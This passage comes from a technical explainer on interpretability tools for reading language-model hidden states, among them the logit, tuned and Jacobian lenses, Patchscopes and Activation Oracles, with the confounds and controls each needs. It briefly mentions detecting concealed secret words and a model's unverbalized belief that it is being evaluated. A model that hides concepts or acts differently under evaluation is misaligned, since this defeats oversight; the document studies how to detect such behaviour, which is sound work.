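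They also found that in the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix had barely moved from the identity. With the constant removed, its readouts became nearly the same as the logit lens's, so its better predictions in those layers came from a constant that is the same for every prompt. A lens that always favours common words will predict better than one that gives "vah", even if it extracts no information from the layer.

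The choice of lens matters less when the goal is to track the final answer. *Surrogate Fidelity* replaced the logit lens with tuned lenses on 100 yes-or-no questions and found no sign that this changed its results much, though the check used a single training seed and only some of the layers.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens starts from a different question: if one nudged the hidden state at this layer, how would the final states change? Suppose somebody adds a tiny vector $\delta$ to the state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$. The final state at that position is the middle state plus all later updates $F_k$, so to first order it changes by

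$$\frac{\partial h_{L,t}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta = \Big(I + \frac{\partial}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k\Big)\,\delta$$

The identity matrix $I$ stands for the nudge travelling straight up the residual stream. The second term is the later layers' response to it. Attention also carries the nudge to later tokens, so the final states at positions $t' > t$ change too. Gurnee and colleagues collect these derivatives in a matrix, the Jacobian, and average it over source positions, over target positions from $t$ onwards, and over prompts:

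$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Setting $J_\ell = I$ ignores how later layers respond and gives the logit lens. The two lenses agree at the last layer because no layers follow it.

The tuned lens is a fitted map, so it can use anything in a state that correlates with the answer, even if the answer reaches the output from another token. The derivative measures only how a change in this state would affect the output.

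The Jacobian lens can correct a change of direction while leaving a constant preference for some words in place, because the derivative of a constant is zero. In the two-dimensional example, if the later layers undo a 90-degree rotation, $J_\ell$ equals the matrix that undoes it, and the lens correctly gives "cheese". If they instead add $(0.5, 0)$ on every prompt, $J_\ell$ is still the identity, and the lens makes the same mistake as the logit lens. In Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard that as a feature, since they built the lens to find concepts, not to predict the output. But it is a drawback for anyone comparing the probabilities of two words, as the photographs of cats showed for the logit lens.

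### Why the lens averages over many prompts

A Jacobian from one prompt mixes a concept's general effect on the model's output with its effect specific to that prompt. On the question about legs, strengthening "spider" makes "8" more likely. As an invented example, suppose strengthening "spider" raises the score of "spider" by 1 on each of 1,000 prompts, and the score of "8" by 5 on only the ten prompts that ask about legs. A Jacobian from one of those ten would associate the direction mainly with "8". Averaged over all 1,000 prompts, the increase is 1 for "spider" and 0.05 for "8", so the average Jacobian would associate the direction mainly with "spider".

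Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text resembling the model's training data. Averaging at all matters more than the number of sequences. With about ten, the lens already beat both other lenses at recovering intermediate concepts, and more data brought modest improvements. The text needs no labels. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, points out that the resulting matrices are specific to one version of one model but don't depend on the task, so the same set works for any later prompt.

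### Noise, concepts, imminent output

In Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens's readouts are mostly noise through roughly the first third of the layers. From about 38% to 92% of the way through the model, they tend to name abstract concepts, including some that appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. In the last few layers, they switch to the word the model is about to write.

In one test, the model had to think about citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook", in the middle of "crookedly", the middle layers gave words such as "fruit", "thinking" and "orange", and the final layers gave "edly". When Claude Opus 4.5, another Anthropic model, worked out $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$, the intermediate result 21 reached the top of the list at around layer 71, 42 followed about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, reached the top only at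 the end.

The boundaries also show up in summary statistics. The lens's top words almost never match the model's next token in the early layers, match it slightly more often in the middle, and far more often at the very end. In the middle band, the same top word also tends to persist from one token to the next. But these statistics come from the lens, so the early noise might reflect a failure of the lens rather than an absence of concepts. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know which it is. One would expect an average linear map to approximate the remaining layers poorly when applied to the first layers, because they are furthest from the output.

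They therefore tested the lower boundary without the lens. In sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, they replaced the country's embedding with a blend of two countries' embeddings,

$$e = (1 - \alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A,$$

and varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. In the early layers the hidden state moved smoothly from one country to the other as $\alpha$ increased. From around layer 38 it stayed close to one of the two and jumped to the other at a threshold. So something does change in the model at that depth. What the test detects, however, is the model settling between two meanings, and a meaning with no competitor may be present earlier. Indeed, for unblended country names the lens began to show the country only a few layers in.

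The number 38 can't be assumed to apply to other models. In the Dallas prompts, the Jacobian lens already showed the state's name about a fifth of the way up Gemma-3-4B-it. *U-Space* chooses one layer in advance instead of searching for a boundary, about two-thirds of the way up each model (layer 40 of 60, 42 of 64 and 27 of 40). This keeps researchers from picking whichever layer gives the best result, but it assumes that the same relative depth works well across models.

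### The same computation, six layers earlier

Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, shows how much the choice of lens can change the layer at which a concept first seems to appear. The model is a small transformer with 125 million parameters and 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, built so that its units are easier to interpret. Given "It was the best of times, it was the", it continues with "worst". Oskin decoded what each layer's attention and MLP add to the residual stream, first with the logit lens and then with the tuned lens.

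With the logit lens, words related to the completion appear only in layers 9 to 11, and everything earlier looks like noise. With the tuned lens, "worst" is already among the top five words for the MLP at layer 3. At layer 5 the MLP's top word is "opposite", and attention yields "ever", "imaginable" and "possible", words that go with a superlative. Oskin concludes that the tuned lens makes related words visible six layers earlier, half the depth of the network.

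The six-layer difference may not be due entirely to the lens, because the two readings also differ in token position. The logit-lens column always uses the final token, while the tuned-lens column uses whichever token gave the most relevant words. Being free to choose the token makes it more likely that the concept will be found in an early layer.

The layer-3 reading also fits the objection to the tuned lens. "Worst" is the model's final answer, so the lens may show it early only because the state at layer 3 makes that answer likely. Even there, "worst" ranks fifth, after words like "confusion" and "frustration". "Opposite" is better evidence because the model never outputs it here. These results all come from one prompt and one training run of the model.

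*J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face site, made a cleaner comparison by changing only the lens. It applied two lenses to Gemma-3-4B on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and was the top concept from layer 22 to 24, after which words like "legs" and "claws" ranked higher.

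| Model and prompt | Word | Logit lens | Other lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer model, "best of times" (Oskin) | "worst" and related words | layer 9 | layer 3 (tuned) |
| Gemma-3-4B, animal that spins webs (*J-Space*) | "spider" or "spiders" | after layer 26 | layer 21 (Jacobian) |
| Gemma-3-4B-it, state containing Dallas (Zahedi and colleagues) | the state's name | layer 22 (median) | layer 7 (Jacobian) |

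A claim that a concept appears at layer $N$ is therefore incomplete. Written out in full, an onset layer is something like

$$N(\Lambda, t, w, k) = \min\{\ell : \mathrm{rank}_{\Lambda}(w \mid h_{\ell,t}) \le k\},$$

the first layer at which lens $\Lambda$, applied at position $t$, places the word $w$ among its top $k$. Changing any of the four can change $N$ while the model does exactly the same thing. Even "spider" and "spiders" are different values of $w$. An onset of 21 from one study and 26 from another may thus describe the same computation, and subtracting one from the other means nothing unless the studies used the same lens and criterion.

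The earliest onset that any lens gives can be misleading. An early "8" from a tuned lens may show only that "8" is predictable, and searching more lenses, positions and layers makes it more likely that the word will turn up somewhere by chance. There is a better case for using the earliest onset when it comes from the Jacobian lens, because nobody fitted that lens to questions about spiders. If it finds "spiders" at layer 21, that information was very probably in the state by then. The logit lens's later onset would then mark the point where the concept's direction lines up with the unembedding.

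How a concept is read from a lens can matter as much as which lens is used. Besides ranking words, Gurnee and colleagues sometimes approximate a state as a sum of a few words' directions, usually at most 25, and count the words used in the sum. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) compared these two ways of reading a concept from the same Jacobian lens. They correlated at only 0.24, and the concept's weight in the sum was exactly zero in 90.9 per cent of cases. The paper also warns against comparing the sizes of Jacobians at different layers, because the residual stream can be rescaled layer by layer without changing what the network computes. This rescaling does not change the ranks, because the final normalisation removes it.

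### Long words and words with several senses

Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens can only identify single tokens. In a test scenario involving blackmail, it returned the fragments "black" and "ext", and its closest result for "photosynthesis" was "phot". It found intermediate concepts much less often as their names grew from one token to four, and averaging the scores of a word's tokens didn't help.

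Gurnee and colleagues offer a "template lens" as a partial remedy. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. They then averaged the hidden states at the end of those passages and found the direction that best separates them from the states before other words. This lens found long words about as often as short ones. It sometimes gave the final answer too early, as expected, since it too is fitted to what the model is about to output.

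Words with several senses raise a different problem. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes out the score that the Jacobian lens gives a token $w$:

$$z_w = \frac{d_w \cdot h_\ell}{r}, \qquad d_w = (\Gamma J_\ell)^{\top} u_w$$

Here $u_w$ is the token's row of the unembedding. The final normalisation supplies $\Gamma$, a fixed rescaling of each coordinate, and $r$, the overall size of $J_\ell h_\ell$. The vector $d_w$ doesn't depend on the prompt, so each token has one fixed direction per layer. "Mouse" therefore has the same direction for the rodent and the computer accessory, and a high score for it doesn't show which meaning applies. To tell them apart, one has to look at the scores of other words, such as "rat" or "keyboard".

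### Does an average Jacobian resemble any real one?

Averaging can also remove things. A rotation by 90 degrees to the left and one by 90 degrees to the right both preserve the length of every vector, but their average is

$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}0 & -1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ -1 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},$$

which turns every vector into zero. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, make this objection in general form: an average Jacobian has no reason to behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it. They illustrate it with four open models, comparing how strongly the average and the individual Jacobians stretch vectors between the middle layer and the output.

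Their analysis then works out what the average does keep. For a direction $v$ in the hidden state,

$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

The first factor, $a$, is the average size of the effect that a nudge along $v$ has on the final states. The other two lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistent that effect is across later tokens ($\rho_\tau$) and across contexts ($\rho_c$). The lens doesn't detect even a direction with a strong effect if that effect points a different way in each context.

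Suppose that a nudge along some direction at "mouse" moves the final state by $(2, 0)$ in texts about animals and by $(0, 2)$ in texts about computers. Each effect has length 2, but their average, $(1, 1)$, has length 1.41, so $\rho_c$ is about 0.71. If the two effects were opposite, $\rho_c$ would be 0. Applying the theory to word senses is an extrapolation, because Ostrow and colleagues tested it on an idealised statistical filter and a toy transformer. Their example of context changing a direction's effect is a prompt containing "today is opposite day". A prompt that makes a harmless word stand for something else changes the effect in much the same way, so the lens may well miss the new meaning while that meaning still depends on the prompt. The lens has a better chance of detecting it once later layers have rewritten it in a form that works the same way in every context.

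The theory also suggests that some of the persistence in Sonnet 4.5's middle band may come from how the lens works. Averaging over later tokens favours effects that stay steady from token to token, such as a document's topic, over fast-changing ones, such as the type of the next word. This can't explain all of the persistence, because the same averaging at the early layers produced almost none.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) gives a more favourable account, in which the average Jacobian approximates the best linear readout. The argument rests on Stein's lemma. For a Gaussian variable $x$ with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$,

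$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(x - \mu)\,g(x)\big],$$

so the average slope of $g$ equals the slope of the best straight-line fit. Ostrow and colleagues reply that hidden states are far from Gaussian, with a few activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* does include terms for such deviations, which leaves their size as the real disagreement. The template lens hints that they matter. Gurnee and colleagues motivate it with the same lemma, as an approximation to the Jacobian lens, yet it tends to jump to the answer where the Jacobian lens shows the steps.

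Attempts to repeat the results have had mixed success. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and calls the lens useful but limited. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a LessWrong post, found that it did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested, whether averaged over 30 sequences or 150. Part of that test measured how highly each lens ranked the correct answer, and the Jacobian lens is also poor at predicting outputs in Sonnet 4.5. But the post reports that it also did worse on the task where, according to its theory, it should do better. Too little data probably doesn't explain this, since ten sequences were enough in Sonnet 4.5. GPT-2 is a far smaller model, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the structure they found depends on size. Anyone fitting the lens to a small model could first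 test it on prompts with a known intermediate step, like the spider example.

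## Patchscopes: reading a hidden state by placing it in another prompt

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that copies a hidden state into a second prompt, which the model continues as if the state had arisen there. The method needs no training and can return a whole description, whereas a lens gives a probability for every word in the vocabulary. But the model writing the description already contains a great deal of information, and the text doesn't show how much of the description came from the copied state.

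### The choices in a Patchscope

Four choices pick out the hidden state to inspect: a source prompt $S$, a position $i$ in it, a model $M$ and a layer $\ell$. Five more determine how to read it. These are an inspection prompt $T$, a position $i^*$ in that prompt, a map $f$ that may adjust the state on the way, a model $M^*$ that runs the inspection prompt, and the inspection layer $\ell^*$ where the copy goes in. In the simplest case $M^*$ is the same model as $M$, and $f$ leaves the state alone. The copying step is a replacement,

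$$\bar h^{\,\ell^*}_{i^*} \leftarrow f\big(h^{\ell}_{i}\big),$$

where $\bar h$ stands for hidden states in the inspection run.

Suppose a researcher wants to read the state at "mouse" after layer 12 in the sentence "She put out some cheese for the mouse". The researcher runs the model on this sentence and saves that vector. The model then runs through layer 12 on a token-identity prompt, which repeats a few arbitrary words and ends in a placeholder, such as "tree → tree; seven → seven; blue → blue; x". The researcher replaces the vector at "x" with the saved one and runs the remaining layers. Following the pattern of the three pairs, the model will probably write an arrow and repeat the last item. The token-identity prompt doesn't mention a mouse, so if the model writes "mouse", the word almost certainly came from the copied vector.

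The researcher can also plot the probability of a chosen word across source layers instead of collecting text. This involves adding an arrow after the placeholder and reading the word's probability at the arrow for each source layer.

This prompt is poorly suited to telling the two senses of "mouse" apart, because a faithful repetition gives "mouse" for both the rodent and the computer accessory. A description prompt works better. It lists a few subjects, each followed by a short description, and ends with the placeholder, so the model then describes whatever the copied state represents.

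### How the logit lens fits in

If the copy goes into the last layer, the model can only normalise the vector and apply the unembedding. No attention layers remain to bring in information from the inspection prompt, so the prompt's wording makes no difference. This is the logit lens when $f$ is the identity and the tuned lens when $f$ is a trained affine map. The average Jacobian could also be used as $f$.

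A lower inspection layer changes what happens to the later layers' contributions. If the copy goes into the layer it came from, the final state at the placeholder is

$$\tilde h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} \tilde F_k,$$

where $\tilde F_k$ is what layer $k$ adds in the inspection run. The logit lens sets this sum to zero, and the Jacobian lens approximates its effect with an average linear response. The Patchscope computes it in full, but with attention drawing on "tree" and "seven" instead of on the cheese.

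In the two-dimensional example, a middle layer stored the cheese state as $(-0.2, 1.0)$, and the logit lens gave "battery" a probability of 0.72. If the MLPs in the later layers undo the rotation regardless of the surrounding text, they also add $(1.2, -0.8)$ in the inspection run, bringing the probability of "cheese" to 0.61. But if the correction came from attention to the word "cheese" in the source sentence, it doesn't happen in the inspection run, and the Patchscope may also give the wrong word.

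| Set-up | Inspection prompt | Map $f$ | Inspection layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | makes no difference | identity | last |
| Tuned lens | makes no difference | trained affine map | last |
| Token identity | repeated words, then a placeholder | identity | same as the source layer |
| Description | described subjects, then a placeholder | identity | same as the source layer |
| Attribute extraction | "The largest city in x" | identity | each layer in turn |

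### Decoding the next token

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested the token-identity prompt on the logit lens's usual task, predicting a model's next word from a middle layer. They took passages from a large text collection, copied the hidden state at each passage's last position into the prompt, and checked whether the most probable next word matched the model's top prediction for the original passage. They evaluated LLaMA2 13B, Vicuna 13B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 12B on 2,000 passages.

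From layer 10 upwards, the Patchscope outperformed both the logit lens and a tuned lens in all four models, with gains of up to 98 per cent in layers 18 to 22. Below layer 10, every method performed poorly, with the tuned lens slightly ahead and the Patchscope about level with the logit lens.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues built the tuned lens in this comparison by using least squares to fit an affine map that brings the middle state close to the final state. Belrose and colleagues instead trained theirs to match the final probabilities, which is closer to what the test measures, so their version might have narrowed the gap. Still, the Patchscope's good result is unsurprising, because it runs the state through the model's own remaining layers, while the lenses skip them or replace them with a single matrix.

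When the researchers put the state into a prompt with no repeated words, only padding and one token, the model predicted the next word less well overall. The choice of repeated words mattered much less. Five randomly generated versions of the prompt gave similar results in LLaMA2, particularly in the upper layers.

### Attributes of a subject

A second experiment compared Patchscopes with linear probes. Each item had a subject, a relation and an object, such as the United States, "largest city" and New York City. The researchers ran GPT-J on a passage that mentioned the subject, copied the state at the subject's last token ("States") into the placeholder of "The largest city in x", and checked whether the object appeared in the next 20 tokens generated. After filtering, they had 1,453 items in 12 tasks. The probes were logistic regressions, trained separately for each layer.

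The Patchscope was significantly more accurate on six tasks and significantly worse on one. The other five showed no significant difference.

| Task | Probe (%) | Patchscope (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Company's CEO | 5.0 | 47.8 |
| Country a food comes from | 5.1 | 63.8 |
| Country's currency | 17.7 | 51.0 |
| Outside colour of a fruit | 35.5 | 71.0 |
| Phase of a substance | 73.8 | 91.9 |
| Broader category of an object | 65.6 | 54.8 |

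The comparison favored the Patchscope because a probe can only answer with labels from its training data. Most chief executives run one company, so the right answer for an unseen company is usually a name that isn't in that data. On tasks left out of the main comparison, including capital cities, the probe scored zero. The Patchscope's open vocabulary is a real advantage, but it doesn't show that the Patchscope extracts more from the hidden state.

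The scoring also gave the Patchscope many attempts. For each source layer, the researchers tried every inspection layer and counted the item as correct if any of them produced the answer. In a model with 32 layers, a method with a 1 per cent chance of hitting the answer by luck at each layer would succeed at least once in

$$1 - 0.99^{32} \approx 27.5\%$$

of cases, if the attempts were independent. They are not, since neighbouring layers tend to produce similar text, but the true figure is still well above 1 per cent.

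### From a country to a princess

Ghandeharioun and colleagues used the description prompt to trace how a model puts together a multi-word name. Their prompt described Syria as a "Country in the Middle East", Leonardo DiCaprio as an "American actor" and Samsung as a South Korean corporation, and ended in "x". They copied the state at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" into the position of the "x", using the same layer of Vicuna 13B in both runs.

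| Layer | Generated description | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | "Country in the United Kingdom" | Wales |
| 3 | a European country | Wales |
| 4 | a title for queens, whether they reign or are married to a king | a royal title |
| 5 | "Title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales" | the title Princess of Wales |
| 6 | "Diana, Princess of Wales (1961-1997), the first wife of Prince Charles" | the person |

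The descriptions cover more and more of the phrase, from right to left. This fits attention's role, which is to bring information about "Princess" and "Diana" from earlier positions to the column at "Wales". Other names show the same progress, though their early descriptions are stranger. In Pythia 12B, "Alexander the Great" was described as Great Britain, the Great Depression and Wall Street before it was described as the ancient ruler at layer 5. "Will Smith" was first described as the Smithsonian in Vicuna and as the gun maker Smith & Wesson in Pythia.

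To check that these examples were typical, the researchers measured how much the generated descriptions overlapped with Wikipedia's for the 200 most and 200 least popular subjects in a question-answering dataset. In Vicuna, the overlap rose over the first five layers and then slowly declined. It was much lower for the less popular subjects.

By layer 6, the column has gathered enough context for Vicuna to finish identifying Diana without the source prompt. The identification may not be complete at that point, because the copied state still passes through all the layers above the sixth, which can add information that it doesn't yet contain. Her dates and her marriage need not be in the vector if it contains enough about "Diana", "Princess" and "Wales" for the later layers to retrieve them. The logit lens detects a result only when it is finished and expressed in the coordinates of the output,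 so the two tools can give quite different onset layers for the same computation.

The paper also tested using one model to read another's hidden states. Descriptions of Vicuna 7B's states were generally better when Vicuna 13B generated them. But using a larger model did not help with Pythia, where the smaller model described its own states better than the larger one did.

In a last experiment, the researchers used the copying step to correct Vicuna 13B's answers to 46 two-step questions, such as who runs the company that created Visual Basic. The model could answer each step separately. When the researchers copied a hidden state from the end of the question to an earlier position, the model answered 50 per cent correctly, against about 20 per cent without the copying. This suggests that the copied states held usable information, but the researchers knew where to copy because they had built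 the questions, and they again counted an answer as correct if any pair of layers produced it.

### Reading the state or recalling the answer

Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the computation after the copy can add information. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) test how much of a typical reading comes from that computation in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They use "privileged information" to mean information that one can learn from a model's internal states but not from the text it received.

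They began with a baseline that uses no hidden states, giving the model the source text and the question in plain words on six of the attribute tasks. Llama-3.1-8B answered 64 per cent correctly, while a Patchscope on the same model averaged 38 per cent, even though any of 32 inspection layers could supply the answer. For Ministral-8B, an open model from Mistral, the figures were 68 and 27 per cent.

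This shows that a model can solve the tasks without privileged access, so the tasks can't establish it. Patchscopes may still read information from the states, since the baseline was given the whole text and the Patchscope was given only a single vector.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether such a vector might simply encode the source text. They trained a model to reconstruct the text from one hidden state, then answered the questions from the reconstruction. The reconstructions were rough. In one, a phrase about moving into Pizza Hut Park named the Emirates Stadium instead. Even so, they yielded more correct answers than the Patchscope on three of the six tasks (currencies, foods and products). The Patchscope did better on athletes' positions, athletes' sports and constellations.

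A Patchscope is elaborate enough to disambiguate a word itself, so it may write about a rodent even if the early state at "mouse" holds only a trace of "cheese". The same may have happened in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, where Patchscopes found the correct answer in about a quarter of reasoning steps in which the logit lens did not. Some of those states may have held the answer in a form that the lens misses, but in other cases the inspection run may have computed the answer itself.

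To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on biographies and interviews about fictional people, each with a country, a favourite food, a favourite sport and three other attributes. They then used the original model, which had not been trained on these texts, to read the fine-tuned model's states. A correct answer should therefore have to come from the copied state.

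In the version with made-up names and attributes, such as a sport called Zephyrball, the Patchscope scored zero on all six attributes. The fine-tuned model had learned the facts, with accuracies between 50 and 92 per cent on its training data.

In another version the names and attributes were real but shuffled, so that Mohammad Aziz might come from France and like skiing. The Patchscope named the right sport 24 per cent of the time and the right board game 27 per cent. To measure guessing, the researchers prompted a model 32 times without any hidden states, again counting any correct answer, and it got 19 per cent on both. When they marked the Patchscope's answers against the original, unshuffled attributes, its scores rose to 41 and 47 per cent, which shows that the inspection model was largely guessing from the names.

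The reverse mismatch shows this most clearly. Li and colleagues took hidden states from a model with no information about the invented world and read them with a model that had that information. A faithful reading would have scored zero, but the Patchscope scored between 24 and 50 per cent. Some of the correct answers must be lucky guesses, because this version had many attempts and at most ten possible answers per attribute. Even so, a word like Zephyrball can't have come from the hidden states of a model that had never encountered it.

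The zeros are harder to interpret because the hidden state at a person's name may not contain their favourite food. The model may retrieve it only when asked. In a larger version of the invented world, a linear probe trained on the hidden states at the names averaged only about 25 per cent, so those states held some of the information, but not much. A zero may therefore reflect missing information rather than a failure of the reading method.

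Two controls can help test whether a Patchscope has found a hidden meaning. One is to give the inspection model the source text without any copied state. If the model still names the meaning, the Patchscope's reading is not evidence of anything beyond the text. The other is to copy the state at the same word from a source prompt that lacks the meaning. If the state at "mouse" in the batteries sentence also produces "rodent", the reading comes from the word itself, not from how the model interpreted the word's context.

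### Training the reader

Barez and colleagues point out that patching can also create a mix of activations the model never processed in training, so its later layers may distort what the copied state contains. One remedy is to train the model to read hidden states, but this gives up the main convenience of a Patchscope, which is that it needs no training.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, did this on a large scale and responded directly to Li and colleagues. An Activation Oracle is a fine-tuned copy of a model that takes hidden states as part of its input and answers questions about them. It was trained on about a million examples, with tasks including answering questions about a model's instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about texts, and predicting the words before or after the supplied states.

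The oracle also receives the state in a different way. If $h$ is the placeholder's own state and $v$ the one to inspect, the new state is

$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

The formula rescales $v$ to the length of $h$, so that states from different layers have the same length when they are added. It then adds the rescaled vector to the placeholder's state instead of replacing that state. In an untrained Patchscope, adding would keep the placeholder's full contribution, but training can teach the oracle to discount it.

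Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the test with invented people and shuffled attributes because the original dataset was not public. For the open models, an untrained reader named about 5 per cent of the attributes and the fully trained oracle about 14 per cent. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. The oracles had never seen the biographies or any state from a fine-tuned model, so the improvement suggests that they read information that was in neither the text nor their own weights. The low scores are not as bad as they look, because the fine-tuned models themselves fell to near chance when the researchers rephrased the questions as yes-or-no questions.

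The oracle was also tested on a case closer to a concealed concept. Twenty models had learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. The oracle found the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the models' internals.

Trained readers also have faults. Karvonen and colleagues say that their oracles often guess wrong and answer even when their confidence is low. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines fine-tuned oracles' blind spots for particular concepts, and so distinguishes whether a concept is present in a state from whether an oracle can put it into words. Barez and colleagues call the shortcut of reconstructing the input "severe and prevalent" in existing readers, including trained ones. Training improves the reading but doesn't establish where the answer comes from, so the controls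 are still needed.

### Words that the inspection prompt favours

Any prompt makes some continuations more likely than others, even before anyone copies a hidden state into it. The first description of Diana, "Country in the United Kingdom", has the same form as the prompt's description of Syria. It may be a good reading of "Wales", but the prompt had already made "Country in" a likely opening.

The most basic control is to run the inspection prompt without copying in a hidden state and record the probability of each word of interest. As an invented example, suppose this baseline gives "device" a probability of 0.020 and "rodent" 0.002, and copying in the state at "mouse" changes these to 0.022 and 0.015. "Device" is still more probable, but the copy barely changed its probability, while "rodent" became more than seven times as probable. One can also use the baseline to rescale whole curves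 before comparing them.

The prompt without a copied state is an imperfect baseline, because the letter x is a token with its own associations. The researcher can instead copy in a random vector of the same length as the real state, which shows what the prompt yields when the position holds something meaningless. A real state from an unrelated word at the same layer, such as "table", is a stricter comparison. It has the statistics of a genuine hidden state, so it also shows which words appear after any successful copy. If "rodent" becomes more probable for "table" as well, the increase is little evidence about the mouse.

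No baseline removes the effect of the prompt's wording. When Li and colleagues reworded their questions without changing the meaning, the Patchscope's accuracy fell by only 0.014 on average, but one slight rewording cut performance on the food-origin task by as much as 60 per cent. When they planted a wrong answer in the question, introduced by "I think" or "must be", readings shifted towards it, and the shift was larger for a trained reader than for the Patchscope. An inspection prompt that asks whether "x" refers to a weapon therefore introduces the concept it is meant to detect, which can bias the reading. It is safer to use several prompts that don't name the suspected meaning, and to doubt a concept that appears with only one of them.

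When a question offers two options, their order can also affect the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an Activation Oracle whether a model believed that it was "in evaluation or in deployment", then swapped the options, asked again and averaged the two differences in score. If the state raises the score of "evaluation" relative to "deployment" by $s$, and being named last raises an option's relative score by $b$, the two differences are $s - b$ and $s + b$, and their average is $s$. With $s = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, the first question alone would have given the wrong option. Averaging does not remove a bias towards one of the words that is present in both positions, so the method still needs a baseline.

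Generated text can also vary between runs. When Li and colleagues reran their Patchscope evaluation with the jobs in sequence instead of in parallel, average accuracy rose from 38 to 49 per cent. They attribute this to non-determinism and conclude that Patchscopes are often inconsistent. A difference of a few points between two conditions is therefore weak evidence of a real effect without repeated runs.

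### The placeholder and the inspection layer

Vicuna's descriptions of the hidden state for "Paris Hilton" changed from a type of pasta to the hotel chain to the socialite by layer 5. At layer 7, the description became "Placeholder for a variable or concept", and by layer 10 the model wrote that "x is a placeholder". Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination, and it is probably one reason why the descriptions matched Wikipedia less well after layer 5.

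The leak follows from how attention works. A copy at layer 7 replaces the placeholder's state after that layer, but the states below it still represent the letter x. When the model generates the next tokens, it attends to the placeholder at every layer, so it gets "x" from the lower layers and Paris Hilton from the higher ones. For "James Bond" at layer 10, for example, Vicuna described a "Variable representing the number of the film in the James Bond series".

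The prediction at the placeholder avoids the problem, because everything above the copied state in that column depends only on that state and on earlier tokens, which can't attend to the placeholder. But a token-identity prompt with an arrow after the "x" still has the problem, because the arrow's column also attends to the placeholder's states below the copied one.

Copying into a low layer leaves less of the placeholder for later tokens to attend to, but a state from layer 20 may not suit a layer that normally receives something close to an embedding. When Li and colleagues always copied from layer 15 into the first layer, accuracy on the six tasks dropped to between 6 and 16 per cent. Accuracy fell both because there were no extra attempts and because the two layers were poorly matched. In the 2024 experiments, success was highest when both layers were in the lower to middle part of the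 model, so an inspection layer in that range is a reasonable default. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also suggest copying into several layers at once and trying other placeholders.

The inspection layer should stay the same along a curve, whatever its value. If it always equals the source layer, moving to a higher source layer simultaneously changes the source state, the number of layers left to interpret it, and the number of lower states that still represent "x". Each of these changes could then contribute to a peak at layer 6. With a fixed inspection layer, only the source state changes. Choosing that layer on separate examples also prevents a researcher from picking whichever value produces the expected concept.

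Varying the inspection layer on purpose can still be informative. If a state yields "rodent" when many layers follow the copy but not when few do, the later layers may have inferred the meaning. However, the leak also grows as more layers follow the copy, so it could produce the same pattern. Repeating the comparison with a word whose meaning is not in doubt helps distinguish these explanations.

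### States that describe the next word

The last fault comes from the source state, so changing the inspection prompt cannot remove it. Because states in upper layers increasingly represent the next token, a Patchscope that receives one from "mouse" may repeat or describe the full stop expected to follow the word.

In the attribute experiment, the Patchscope was consistently better than the probe in the early layers and about as good or better in the middle ones. Almost all the cases where it did worse were in the later layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that the attribute may still be in those late states but has become harder for the model's own computation to access. The probe's better results there fit that explanation, because a probe can learn to extract the attribute from wherever the layer stores it.

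If "rodent" fades from a Patchscope's readings after layer 20, the model may still represent that meaning. A useful control is to run the same Patchscope on an ordinary sentence where "mouse" obviously means the animal and is followed by the same word as in the original. If "rodent" fades at the same layers there, the fade comes from the token position and the Patchscope.

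## Comparing two meanings layer by layer and finding where they cross

A word with a hidden meaning also has an ordinary one. To see where one replaces the other, researchers plot a curve for each meaning across the layers and look for the layer where the curves cross. Where they cross depends partly on how the researchers scale and average the curves. Reasonable choices can move the crossover by several layers, so it doesn't reliably show exactly where the model switches meanings.

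### Drawing the two curves

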